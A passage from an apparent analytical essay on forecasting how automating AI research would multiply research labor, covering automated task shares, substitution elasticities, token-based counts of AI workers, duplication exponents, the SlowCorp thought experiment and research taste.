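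In his model, research output rises ninefold if infinitely productive machines take over exactly half of the human tasks. Taking over those tasks accounts for a factor of 4, which is also the ceiling in Tadepalli's formula at σ = 0.5. The remaining factor of 2.25 comes from making the existing machines infinitely productive too. A labor equivalent includes only the factor of 4, because its definition holds experiment compute fixed and an AI laboratory's existing machines include the computers that run experiments.

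Jones assumes that laboratories use a machine for a task only if it does more per dollar than a person. When machines are barely worth using, giving them every task gains nothing. *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a 2026 study of American industries by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, reaches a similar result. Firms automate a task when machines and people cost the same, so the switch itself adds no productivity. Productivity rises afterward because machines improve faster than people. Similarly, raising a laboratory's f from 0.4 to 0.5 may add little labor at first if AI is only just good enough for the newly automated tasks.

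### How well one research task makes up for another

Tadepalli states that no one has estimated σ for AI and human researchers. Modelers have instead borrowed values from studies of how capital substitutes for labor in whole economies. The table shows the results of applying these values to the laboratory with half its work automated.

| Elasticity (σ) | Where the value comes from | AI labor 10 times the staff | Unlimited AI labor |
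|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | METR's note | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.17 | low end of *GATE*'s range | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | Jones's main example | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 0.61 | *GATE*'s central value | 4.3 | 5.9 |
| 0.67 | Full Takeoff Model | 4.6 | 8.2 |
| 0.83 | high end of *GATE*'s range | 5.5 | 59 |

The ceilings range from 2 to 59, but the range is much narrower for a realistic laboratory, which can run only a limited amount of AI. With AI labor at ten times the staff, the values range from 2 to 5.5, and with AI labor equal to the staff, every row gives 2. The choice of σ therefore matters more as computing power grows.

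The best evidence specific to research comes from people working together. Jones reports that Ahmadpoor and Jones (2019) estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technological fields from differences between collaborators. They found bottlenecks in every field, with a median θ of about −1. That supports a σ near 0.5 if an AI system that falls short on one task holds back a project in the same way a weak colleague does.

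As a rough test, Jones also suggests asking whether a field progressed much faster once one of its important tasks became vastly easier. Inverting the matrix for a large regression would take him a lifetime by hand, and his computer does it in a minute. Economics has not sped up by anything close to that factor. The example is good evidence that σ is below 1, but we can't use it to tell 0.3 from 0.6. However, economists also started asking questions that nobody would have tried to answer by hand, so some of the benefit may not appear as faster progress on the old questions.

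### Estimating the share from task length

A laboratory's automated share is hard to observe because nobody outside has a full list of its tasks and the hours spent on each. Tadepalli's Proposition 3 uses AI models' time horizons, which METR measures, to estimate how fast the share grows. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time.

The method ranks all research tasks by length and assumes that AI can do every task up to its time horizon, h, and none above it. The automated share is then the fraction of all working hours that people spent on tasks shorter than h. Tadepalli further assumes that, above some minimum length, the hours in longer tasks follow a power law:

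1 − f is proportional to h^(−k)

The tail index, k, measures how quickly tasks become rarer as they get longer. Tadepalli estimates it at 1.31 from 96 of METR's test tasks that people had completed under timed conditions. At that value, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work, since it multiplies that work by 2^(−1.31), or about 0.4.

If half of the laboratory's work is automated now, one doubling of AI's time horizon raises the share to 80% and a second raises it to 92%. If tasks can't substitute for one another and AI is abundant, the laboratory's labor equivalent rises from 2 times its staff to 5 times and then to 12 times. METR found that the time horizon had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. If that estimate is right and the pace continues, the two doublings would take less than nine months.

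This estimate is uncertain because it depends on only 15 of the 96 tasks, those that took people longer than four hours. Counting all tasks over one hour instead gives a k of 0.52, which means a doubling automates 30% of the remaining work. Data from software developers' real work gives a k of 1.87, or 73%. After a single doubling, the laboratory's research labor equivalent could therefore be anywhere from 2.9 to 7.3 times its staff.

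The longest task in the sample took 18.5 hours, so there is no direct evidence that the power law holds for projects that take weeks or months, which may account for much of a researcher's time. METR also says that its tasks differ systematically from real work because they have a clear scope and automatic scoring. If an AI succeeds only half the time, someone also has to check which attempts succeeded. Tadepalli replies that a stricter standard of 80% success lowers the time horizon but not its growth rate, and his method uses only the growth rate. This is a sound reply for estimating how fast f rises, but calculating a labor equivalent also requires the starting value of f.

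Kwa considers time horizons too poorly defined for this purpose. In METR's note, the automated share instead follows an S-shaped curve as computing power and algorithms improve. Raising the share from 50% to 73% takes a 4.5- to 67-fold improvement, depending on which of his guesses is right. At high shares, his curve behaves much like Tadepalli's because each further improvement by the same factor automates about the same fraction of what remains.

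### What the formulas take for granted

All the task-share formulas treat the list of research tasks as fixed, but automation adds new ones, such as writing instructions for agents and checking their output. Anthropic's staff already found their own attention to be the bottleneck. If half the original tasks are automated and supervision takes a fifth of everyone's time, 100 researchers have only 80 researchers' worth of time for the other half. With no substitution between tasks, they are equivalent to 80/0.5, or 160 researchers, instead of the 200 they would be equivalent to if supervision took no time.

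Jones and Tonetti keep their list of tasks fixed by treating each invention as a new way of doing an old task, as a tractor is a new way of tilling soil. They chose this partly because tasks in their model are complements, so adding a new one could reduce output. That result would make sense for supervision, which takes time without replacing any of the old work. It would make less sense for a new kind of experiment, which a laboratory could choose not to run.

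The line between automated and human tasks is also less sharp than f suggests. In *GATE*, AI can do some tasks slightly beyond its normal ability if given more computing power for each one. These tasks count as automated, but a laboratory short of computing power might leave them to people. The opposite problem arises when AI does a task better than anyone could before. Tadepalli counts this as more AI labor on that task, which treats one outstanding piece of work as worth some number of adequate ones.

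He accepts that exchange reluctantly. He divided research into tasks because simpler models add up all research effort into one total, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The exchange is more believable within a single task, especially for work such as finding bugs, where many attempts can replace one good one. It is least believable for choosing research directions, and Tadepalli says his model leaves out acceleration from AI with better judgment than any person's.

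The ceiling depends on how freely staff can move between tasks. *GATE* lets users assume either that people move to the remaining tasks without difficulty or that they can do only the task they were trained for. The second assumption lowers the ceiling by a factor of 1/(1 − f), which is 2 for the example laboratory.

| Assumptions at f = 0.5 | Staff move freely | Staff cannot move |
|---|---|---|
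| No substitution, abundant AI | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| σ = 0.5, AI labor 10 times the staff | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| σ = 0.61, unlimited AI labor | 5.9 | 3.0 |

In the top row, AI that does half of the work adds nothing if staff cannot move to other tasks, because the remaining tasks get no more labor than before. Real laboratories fall between this case and one where staff move freely. An engineer who no longer writes experiment code can probably learn to review it within weeks, but may need years to become good at deciding which experiments are worth running. The same f should therefore be worth more a year after the AI arrives than in its first month.

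The labor equivalent of automating half of research also depends on which half is automated, and using one σ for every pair of tasks hides this. Suppose that research consists of engineering and direction in equal parts, that neither can replace the other at all, and that tasks within each part have a σ of 0.5. If abundant AI automates all the engineering, everyone moves to direction, which gets twice its old labor, and the equivalent is 2. If the AI instead automates half of the engineering and half of the direction, each part reaches its ceiling of 4, so the equivalent for the whole laboratory is 4.

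## How many researchers' work can the available compute supply?

A company can run only as many AI researchers as its computers allow, and that limit sets X, the automated labor supply. Forecasters estimate it from tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write:

number of researchers = tokens generated per day / tokens per researcher-day

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that one researcher's day of work takes about 500,000:

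10^13 / (5 · 10^5) = 2 · 10^7

The result is 20 million researchers, at a time when leading AI companies employ thousands. The estimate ranges from 2 million to 200 million, because the figure for tokens per researcher-day could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

### Where the numbers come from

The method comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, October 2025), which estimated OpenAI's daily tokens in two ways. The first estimate started from hardware. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for running models, which could do around 10^25 calculations a day. GPT-5, its main model at the time, probably needed 100 to 600 billion calculations per token, so the chips could generate between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. The second estimate started from usage. ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages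 a day, at an assumed 4,000 tokens each, and software developers who paid for direct access to the models added perhaps another 25%, for a total of 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion.

Tokens per human workday are harder to estimate. People think at about 380 words a minute, which comes to 240,000 tokens in eight hours. But a token of human thought may not do the same amount of work as a token from GPT-5, which can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a person would need. Epoch AI therefore also used software tasks from METR. GPT-5 typically generated 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, which scales to 0.8 to 8 million for an eight-hour day.

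Chan and colleagues used only evidence from tasks. They cited a benchmark of AI research tasks by Wijk and colleagues, in which models generated an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours.

| Basis for one day of human work | Amount per day | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of human thought | 240,000 tokens | 80 million |
| METR's software tasks | 0.8–8 million tokens | 2.4–24 million |
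| AI research benchmark | 500,000 tokens | 20 million |
| Calculations in a human brain | about 10^20 calculations | 100,000 |

The last row uses an older approach. *Counting AGIs*, a post from 2024, divided the available computing power by the amount that one AI system as capable as a person would need. Some forecasters have based that amount on the human brain, but nobody knows exactly how many calculations a brain performs, and an AI system may need far more or far fewer. Epoch AI's own median, based on both thinking speed and METR's tasks, was 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

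### Expert skill at today's running cost

Neither estimate means that AI could replace millions of researchers now. Epoch AI counted workers only for tasks that AI could already do. Chan and colleagues assume a future system that has the skill of an expert researcher and costs about as much to run as today's systems.

Current models don't have that skill on all research tasks. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported a trial of six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from Epoch's own research. None met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

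The compute needed to run each AI researcher is harder to judge, because a more skilled model may be larger or may generate more tokens per answer. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses projected shipments of memory chips to estimate how many agents could run on the AI hardware produced worldwide from 2025 through 2027. With the most capable current models, the agents could work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, they could work as many hours as 8 billion employees, or 11 to 57 times as many. If expert-level research required another increase of that size in compute per agent, the 20 million researchers would shrink to between 350,000 and 1.8 million.

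Such a shortage might not last long. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If that trend continued, an expert-level model released at 13 times today's running cost would fall to today's cost a year later. The premise could therefore be wrong for the first such model but right soon afterward.

### How many tokens make a day of research

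The benchmark figure of 500,000 tokens is how much models wrote when they had up to eight hours, but they may not have finished what a good researcher would in that time. The figure also comes from separate tasks that each lasted at most one working day, while a three-month project takes more than sixty. An agent on a long project has to keep earlier results in context, check its work and correct mistakes it made weeks before. Epoch AI notes that memory speed usually limits how fast models can write when they have a lot of text in context, so the same chips would generate fewer tokens on such work.

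OpenAI's staff now use far more tokens than the benchmark runs did. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) reports that the median researcher at the company generated over 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. Codex is OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. Over the first half of 2026, the share of its individual users who gave it at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Token totals alone don't show whether people are getting more work from AI or using more tokens for the same work.

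Token spending provides a rough check. *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* (Kelly, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers each use around $600 of tokens a day, and that some use over $7,000. At $10 per million tokens, the price Epoch AI used for GPT-5's output, the benchmark figure of 500,000 tokens per day of research costs $5, so $600 would buy 120 days of research. But OpenAI counted only 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday. Dividing $600 by 3.1 gives about $194, or 19 million tokens, per agent-workday, which is nearly 40 times the benchmark figure. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens would supply about 500,000 workers instead of 20 million.

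The number of tokens written per agent-workday is probably lower than 19 million, because newer models may cost more than GPT-5 and part of the bill pays for text that agents read. An agent may also do more in eight hours than a person. The check suggests that 20 million is more likely to be too high than too low for how researchers currently use agents.

### Customers and training compete for the same chips

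The 10 trillion tokens are all that OpenAI can generate, and it already sells or gives away most of them. Epoch AI's usage-based estimate counts only tokens that went to ChatGPT users and paying developers. To run 20 million AI researchers, the company would have to stop serving its customers.

Training also takes much of the hardware. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only about 44% of its computing power to run models and the rest for training and experiments. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* (2025) predicts that a leading company will use just 6% of its computing power to run AI researchers, enough for about 1 million copies at 50 times human speed. If 44% of OpenAI's computing power can supply 20 million researchers, 6% can supply 2.7 million.

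Researchers currently use even less. If a company has 4,000 researchers who each use $600 of tokens a day, they use $2.4 million a day in total. Ten trillion tokens a day would cost $100 million at GPT-5's price, so research would take about 2% of the supply. That share is rising quickly. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures use by what researchers' coding agents would cost at public prices. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* measures the world's capacity to run agents, which is growing much more slowly. If both trends continued and OpenAI's capacity grew as fast as the world's, research would need the company's entire supply in about seven months. Well before then, managers would have to decide whether to give compute to researchers or to customers.

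Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that customers' demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to generate them, which raises the price of using them for research. But today's small share is weak evidence about what a company would do with expert-level AI. If an expert AI researcher cost $5 a day, the company would have a strong reason to give up some sales to run more of them, at least until extra researchers stopped being useful.

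### Twenty million workers, 23,500 researchers

A correct count of AI workers gives X, which differs from the labor equivalent because AI workers can do only the automated tasks. If AI can do half of the work at the company with 4,000 researchers, and the elasticity of substitution is 0.61, the constant-elasticity formula shows that adding 20 million AI workers gives a labor equivalent of about 23,500 researchers. Unlimited AI labor would raise it only to about 23,700.

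The table repeats the calculation for the low, middle and high estimates of the AI workforce and for three automated shares.

| Automated share (f) | 2 million AI workers | 20 million | 200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23,000 | 23,500 | 23,600 |
| 90% | 650,000 | 1.2 million | 1.4 million |
| 99% | 2.0 million | 17 million | 104 million |

When half the work is automated, a hundredfold difference in the number of AI workers changes the labor equivalent by less than 3%. A forecaster estimating AI's value to a company in that position can ignore most of the uncertainty about tokens and focus on the automated share and the elasticity. When 99% of the work is automated, the number of AI workers matters a great deal, because the remaining human tasks hold back the rest much less.

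The labor equivalents in every row depend on the elasticity. If no task could make up for another, they would be 8,000, 40,000 and 400,000 for the three shares, whichever estimate of the workforce is right. At a share of 90%, the figure of 1.2 million is 30 times the 40,000 in that case.

Chan and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming AI that can do all the research. The labor equivalent is then the staff plus the AI workers, or about 20 million. This is compatible with a labor equivalent of 23,500 at the same company when its research is only partly automated, but readers who apply the 20 million figure to that case would overstate the value of AI almost a thousandfold.

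### Cheaper copies and better models

Software improvements can enlarge the AI workforce without new chips. If a new method halves the computing power needed to run a model at a given skill level, the same hardware can run twice as many copies. Tadepalli compares such gains to population growth among automated researchers.

Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a given level of performance falls 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level and the test. At those rates, the number of AI workers a fixed budget could pay for would grow 100-fold in eight months to just over two years. Part of the decline comes from cheaper hardware, so software improvements alone would take longer to produce the same growth. Tadepalli found that published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten.

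A company gets the full increase in copies only if it keeps using models of the same skill. If last year's model becomes 13 times cheaper to run, the company can run 13 times as many copies. If it switches to a new model that costs as much as the old one did, it can run no more copies than before, though each is better.

Training efficiency rises when a company needs less computing power to train a model to a given level of skill. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that software improvements double this efficiency about every 4.5 months, which is a more than sixfold increase in a year. A company that spends the same amount on training then gets a more capable model, not six times as many workers. To include this progress in their calculations, Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers grows in proportion to training efficiency, an assumption they call potentially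 questionable.

Nobody has found a better conversion. One copy of the improved model might do as much work as six copies of the old one, or it might do hardly more on routine monitoring but solve a research problem that no number of old copies could.

The company could, however, use more efficient training to free chips for running models, which gives a minimum value for some improvements. Suppose 44 of every 100 chips run models and 30 train them. If training the same model now takes half as many chips, 15 become available to run it, and the company can have 34% more AI workers. If the company trains a better model instead, its managers presumably expect that model to be worth more than the extra workers. This comparison doesn't give an upper limit, and it is less informative if the company mainly wants the better model for its customers.

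Tadepalli models progress in capability as an increase in the automated share rather than in the number of workers. In the example, raising the share from 50% to 90% would multiply the labor equivalent by about 50, while running ten times as many copies at a share of 50% would add less than 1%. With this approach, a forecaster doesn't have to decide how many old copies a better model is worth, but still has to estimate how many more tasks the better model can do.

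The difference between training efficiency and running efficiency also affects the evidence on whether AI progress could drive further progress. Chan and colleagues point out that existing estimates of the returns to research effort measure progress in training efficiency. But the number of AI researchers a company can run depends most directly on running efficiency, and nobody knows whether research effort improves both at a similar rate.

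## Can more researchers make up for better or faster ones?

If a company with 4,000 researchers added 20 million AI workers, it would have about 5,000 times its old workforce. A forecaster needs exchange rates between number, speed and quality to compare that gain with one from faster or more skilled staff. Any single figure for a labor equivalent depends on such rates, even if they are unstated.

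### An exchange rate between staff and speed

Economists often allow for duplicated work by raising the number of researchers to a power, the duplication exponent λ. If a laboratory multiplies its staff by N, its monthly progress rises by a factor of N^λ. When λ is below 1, doubling the staff produces less than twice the progress.

Speed enters differently. People who do everything s times as fast fit s months of work into each month. If nothing else holds them up, progress goes s times as fast. Setting the two gains equal gives the exchange rate:

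s = N^λ

Having N times as many researchers therefore speeds up progress as much as making each researcher N^λ times as fast. To match researchers who work s times as fast, a laboratory needs s^(1/λ) times the staff.

| Duplication exponent (λ) | Speed that 10 times the staff is worth | Staff that 10 times the speed is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.5 times | 316 times |
| 0.7 | 5.0 times | 27 times |
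| 1 | 10 times | 10 times |

The same rule converts a combined increase in number and speed into a single speed multiplier. Davidson and Houlden's 30 AI systems per researcher, each thinking 30 times as fast, are equivalent to making every researcher 900 times as fast if λ is 1, but only 324 times as fast if λ is 0.7 and 117 times if it is 0.4.

Assuming that progress speeds up in proportion to researchers' speed overstates its effect, because training runs do not get shorter when people think faster. At the other extreme, some models give speed no advantage over headcount. Tadepalli adds all research effort together and raises the total to the power λ, so working ten times as fast has the same effect as having ten times the staff. With a λ of 0.4, either change would speed up progress 2.5 times, not ten. A forecaster who borrows a value of λ has to check which inputs it applies to.

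### Evidence on duplication

The low value comes from economics. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) surveys existing estimates and uses 0.4 for the elasticity of research output to labor, meaning that 10% more researchers produce about 4% more research. The model treats equipment as a separate input, so 0.4 is the effect of adding researchers without adding equipment. Output may therefore grow more slowly than headcount partly because researchers wait for machines, and not only because they repeat each other's work. A forecaster who uses 0.4 and then also deducts for scarce experiment compute could count the same shortage twice.

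Davidson's takeoff model uses 0.7, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75 to project technological progress across the whole economy. Neither value comes from an experiment in which an AI company changed only the size of its staff.

Estimates from AI research are much higher. Chan and colleagues average the results that Ho and Whitfill obtained for three subfields and get a λ of 1.40. Ten times as many researchers would then achieve as much as the original staff working 25 times as fast, which is hard to believe. Someone who works ten times as fast can do the jobs of ten colleagues one after another and read each result before starting the next. Ten people could do better only if they brought different knowledge or ideas.

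The figure of 1.40 probably includes the effect of better hardware. Chan and colleagues note that computing power grew rapidly in the years these estimates cover, so some of the progress credited to software research may have come from the added computing power. Ho and Whitfill also measured labor by counting the people who published in each field, which misses those in neighboring fields who contributed to that field's progress.

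Historical data also would not settle λ even if it gave a precise estimate of r, the returns to research effort. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses r as a single number that combines duplication, which economists call "stepping on toes", with the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Two forecasters can therefore agree on r and still disagree about how much faster one researcher would have to work to match ten.

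### SlowCorp, NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp

Another way to judge the value of extra labor is to imagine losing some. Chan and colleagues argue that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers, or if they worked at a tenth of the speed. The loss of speed would slow progress more. With a λ of 0.7, a tenth of the staff would make about a fifth of the progress, while the full staff working at a tenth of the speed would make a tenth.

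In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland develop the idea with three imaginary AI companies. Each has the same total amount of computing power, equal to 10 million H100 chips running for a year, but their staff have different lengths of time to use it.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
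| Staff | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality | nobody above NormalCorp's median | like a leading AI company | everyone world-class |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future. SlowCorp has one-fiftieth of NormalCorp's working time and one-fifth of its staff, with none of the best people. AutomatedCorp has 200,000 AI researchers, each working 50 times as fast as a person.

Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved. He argues that if losing that much labor makes a company ten times slower, a similar gain should make it at least ten times faster. His best guess is that AutomatedCorp would be about 20 times faster. Someone who thinks SlowCorp would be slowed drastically but AutomatedCorp would hardly speed up has to explain why returns to labor fall off just above the amount companies happen to have today.

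The two steps differ in headcount because Greenblatt and Lifland expect duplication to get worse as a company grows. Going from 800 to 4,000 people at a λ of 0.7 multiplies speed by 3.1, while going from 4,000 to 200,000 at a λ of 0.3 multiplies it by 3.2. Multiplying each by the 50-fold difference in working time gives gains of about 154 and 162 times, before accounting for quality.

Greenblatt's answer of ten is therefore much lower than the 154-fold gain in labor. All three companies have the same computing power, and he evidently expects that limit to hold back a company with abundant labor. If 154 times the labor makes progress ten times faster, each tenfold increase in labor makes progress about 2.9 times faster.

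Speed contributes much more than headcount. AutomatedCorp's 200,000 fast researchers do as much work in a day as 10 million at normal speed. But with a λ of 0.3, 10 million normal-speed researchers would make progress only 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, compared with 162 times for the smaller, faster workforce. A company that can choose would do better to run fewer copies at higher speed, unless doing so wastes a great deal of computing power. Even if running at 50 times human speed halved the number of copies, the remaining 100,000 would still make progress about 130 times as fast as NormalCorp. The factor of 50 includes a factor of three for AI working around the clock.

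### Is losing labor the mirror image of gaining it?

Greenblatt and Lifland list several reasons why the two steps might not match. One is that SlowCorp has only a week, and people need some of that time to get started, so it may do worse than its lack of labor alone would suggest. They propose giving it two weeks instead.

A company may also have balanced its spending between staff and computing power, so that moving far from that balance in either direction wastes money. Similarly, a wheat farm with 100 times less water produces far less, but one with 100 times more water gains little unless it also has more land. Greenblatt doubts that this matters much for AI. The computing power used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, and research has kept advancing at very different ratios of labor to computing power.

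One reply to the post drew the opposite conclusion from that history. Computing power increased enormously, but over many years, and researchers changed their methods as it grew. But SlowCorp would suddenly have about 625,000 H100 chips for every researcher and no established way to use them. It also could not complete a normal training run, which takes longer than a week. Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to ignore the training-run problem, but SlowCorp would still lack established methods for using so much computing power.

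A fairer comparison would use a SlowCorp from a world that had always been short of labor. Companies there might have automated routine experiments years earlier and designed training runs that finish in a day. The reader who made this objection still expected such a company to progress more slowly than today's, but did not know how much more slowly. That removes most of the support for the factor of ten, which rests on the intuition that SlowCorp would be nearly helpless. The objection applies less to AutomatedCorp, whose staff would have 50 years of working time to develop new methods.

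Another reader worried about duplication. A thousand research groups working in parallel might find the same 20 insights 50 times over, and the difficulty of managing them could grow faster than their number. This reader thought a factor of ten was more likely than a factor of 20. The reply was that duplication reduces only the gain from headcount. Even if λ were 0.4, about the lowest value in use, 50 times the staff would be worth about a fivefold increase in speed, and the staff would also be working 50 times as fast.

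Greenblatt and Lifland support the symmetry with a thought experiment about aliens. Suppose another planet has as much computing power as ours, but its researchers are 50 times slower than humans and no better than our median researcher. For those aliens, moving from their NormalCorp to their AutomatedCorp would look much like our move from SlowCorp to NormalCorp. They could argue, as people here do, that faster and better researchers would add little, and they would be wrong. This is a good reason to distrust the assumption that returns to labor run out at exactly our level. We can't learn from it where returns do run out, but Greenblatt and Lifland accept that experiments with different amounts of labor could show this.

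### A limit on useful researchers

Assuming any fixed λ above zero implies that enough researchers can produce any rate of progress. Trammell rejects that assumption in *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* (July 2026). He starts by noting that a company can at least make twice as many goods if it doubles its workers, machines and land, and the extra goods are valuable. But doubling the researchers in a laboratory might only produce the same discovery twice, and the second copy is worth almost nothing.

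Trammell calls the means of dividing up research and combining the results "parallelization technology". In his model, the research effort that counts is the smaller of two quantities:

effective research input = min(raw research input, parallelization technology)

His example of such technology is Anthropic's agent teams, in which several AI agents coordinate their work on one project. Better coordination lets a project use more agents at once, but at any moment there is a limit beyond which another researcher adds nothing.

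Two things limit how far more researchers can make up for better or faster ones in AI research. First, experiments contain long chains of calculations that depend on earlier ones, so extra chips let a company run more experiments but not finish each one sooner. Second, a million researchers have to learn from one another's results, agree on who does what and avoid duplicating plans. They also can't try everything at once. Trammell calculates that just storing every possible version of a model with 10 trillion one-bit parameters would take a structure so large that light could not cross it in the age of the universe.

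The table compares three ways of modeling a very large workforce. The last row corresponds to the company with 20 million AI workers. The limit of 100 times the staff is invented, because Trammell doesn't estimate it.

| Staff multiplied by | λ = 0.7 throughout | λ = 0.3 throughout | λ = 0.7, limit at 100 times the staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.0 times the speed | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 25 | 4.0 | 25 |
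| 5,000 | 388 | 13 | 25 |

The three columns differ by at most a factor of 2.5 for a tenfold expansion, but by a factor of 30 for the largest expansion. Past experience gives little basis for choosing between them. Chan and colleagues point out that economists have checked these equations against growth of a few percent a year, and that with infinite labor the equations predict infinite progress in finite time.

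Duplication could also worsen gradually instead of reaching a sudden limit. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a growing AI workforce might first divide up the work that is easiest to divide, leaving work that is harder and harder to divide. Greenblatt and Lifland's drop from 0.7 to 0.3 has the same effect.

Trammell thinks that laboratories have usually run short of researchers before reaching the limit, which would explain why earlier models could leave it out. He also expects automation to raise the limit sharply at first. A new copy of an AI system can start with everything another copy knows, while a new employee may need months to catch up. After that jump, the outcome depends on how fast parallelization technology improves:

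- If it improves at least as fast as the AI workforce grows, the standard models give the right answer.
- If it improves faster than AI technology in general but more slowly than the workforce grows, progress still accelerates without end, but less quickly.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the rate of progress once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

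Nobody has measured which case applies, but Trammell proposes a test. Researchers could give larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as speeding up the training of a small language model, and see how far each group gets in a fixed time. The results would show λ and the point at which more agents stop helping. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how far that point moves. But one well-scored problem might be much easier to divide than a company's whole research program.

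### First-year students and Alec Radford

Substituting more researchers for better ones is harder to justify than substituting them for faster ones. Many models combine number and quality by multiplying the number of researchers by their average productivity. Tadepalli objects that, in such models, enough first-year students would outdo Alec Radford. If a student is one ten-thousandth as productive as Radford, 10,001 students would outdo him. Assuming a lower productivity for the students doesn't avoid this conclusion, because any positive value multiplied by enough students exceeds Radford's.

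Even with a lower λ, a finite number of students could match Radford. If duplication reduces the value of headcount but not of quality, and λ is 0.4, matching Radford takes 10,000^(1/0.4) students, or 10 billion, which is more than the number of people alive. The exchange would be impossible only with a limit like Trammell's or a task that students can't do at all.

Substituting more researchers for better ones is more reasonable when someone may succeed by chance and the success is easy to recognize. If each student has one chance in a thousand of finding a faster training method, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 3,000 students working independently will find one, and timing the results is enough to identify it. Numbers help less in choosing a research program for the next two years. One of the 3,000 proposals may be excellent, but recognizing it takes much of the judgment the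 students lack.

In Tadepalli's task-based model, if students can do only half of the tasks, any number of them working without an expert produces no research, because the other half never gets done. If Radford does the other half, even unlimited students would make him only as productive as 5.9 Radfords, at an elasticity of substitution of 0.61.

Within each task, however, Tadepalli still lets number replace quality, and he admits that his own criticism of the standard model applies there.

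The admission matters because the result depends on how a modeler divides research into tasks. If "choosing experiments" is one task and AI can do it adequately, then enough adequate choices can replace Radford's. If "choosing experiments as well as Radford" is a separate task, AI has not yet automated it, and no number of copies will help. The same AI system would therefore have a higher automated task share under the first description. Chan and colleagues conclude from the same doubt that, if no crowd of mediocre researchers can replace a genius, a more capable AI may add more research labor than it would in models that count it as a larger number of researchers.

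### Research taste

The AI Futures Project avoids that conversion by giving quality its own place in the calculation. *Research taste* is its term for skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. In the model that the group describes in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), taste multiplies the value of every experiment:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

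Experiment throughput depends on coding labor and experiment compute. Doubling research taste has the same effect as doubling throughput, but it doesn't require more coders or chips.

In the model, the median human researcher has a research taste of 1 and someone at the 99.9th percentile has a taste of 3.7. A laboratory with a taste of 3.7 that runs 100 experiments a month would learn as much as one with median taste that runs 370.

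More coders can make up for some of that difference, but perhaps not all. The model raises the amount of coding labor to a power of about 0.5 and combines it with experiment compute, which limits how much coding can achieve. The modelers' 90% interval for the speedup from unlimited coding labor runs from 2 to 201 times. If the speedup is only 2 times, a laboratory with median taste could never catch one with a taste of 3.7 by adding coders, though it could easily overtake it if the speedup is 201 times.

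The modelers therefore expect better taste to contribute more than cheaper copies once AI has automated all coding. Extra coding then helps less and less because compute for experiments is scarce, while better taste gets more out of the same compute. If taste improves fast enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, progress can keep accelerating with no further gains in coding or computing power, which the modelers call a "taste-only singularity". Chan and colleagues cite some evidence that AI can acquire such judgment, from work in which AI systems were, in some situations, better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed.

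There is much less evidence for the scale itself. The model assumes that each standard deviation of skill multiplies taste by the same factor, about 1.5. A survey of 12 people roughly supports this within the human range, and the model extrapolates beyond it. An AI three times as far above the median as someone at the 99.9th percentile would have a taste of 3.7³, or about 51, before the model's allowance for limits on taste. Nobody has observed a researcher that good or knows whether experiments 51 times as valuable exist.

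Combining different researchers' tastes brings back a version of the Radford problem. The model replaces people with AI once the AI has better taste, then uses the average taste of everyone who remains. In a lab of 1,000 people with a taste of 1, replacing one of them with someone whose taste is 3.7 raises the average by only 0.3%. But if that person decides what the other 999 work on, the lab may gain almost the full factor of 3.7. A reader raised this objection, and one of the modelers agreed that a different way of combining tastes would be better. A faithful model would have to track how much experiment compute each researcher controls.

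Taste may also depend in part on how many experiments a laboratory runs. Another reader argued that researchers acquire taste by seeing how experiments turn out, and that it goes out of date as the field adopts new methods. A laboratory with few chips would then run fewer experiments, and its researchers would also get worse at choosing them. Extra coders who let a laboratory run more experiments could improve its researchers' taste as well as its output.

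## How does more research labor become faster progress?

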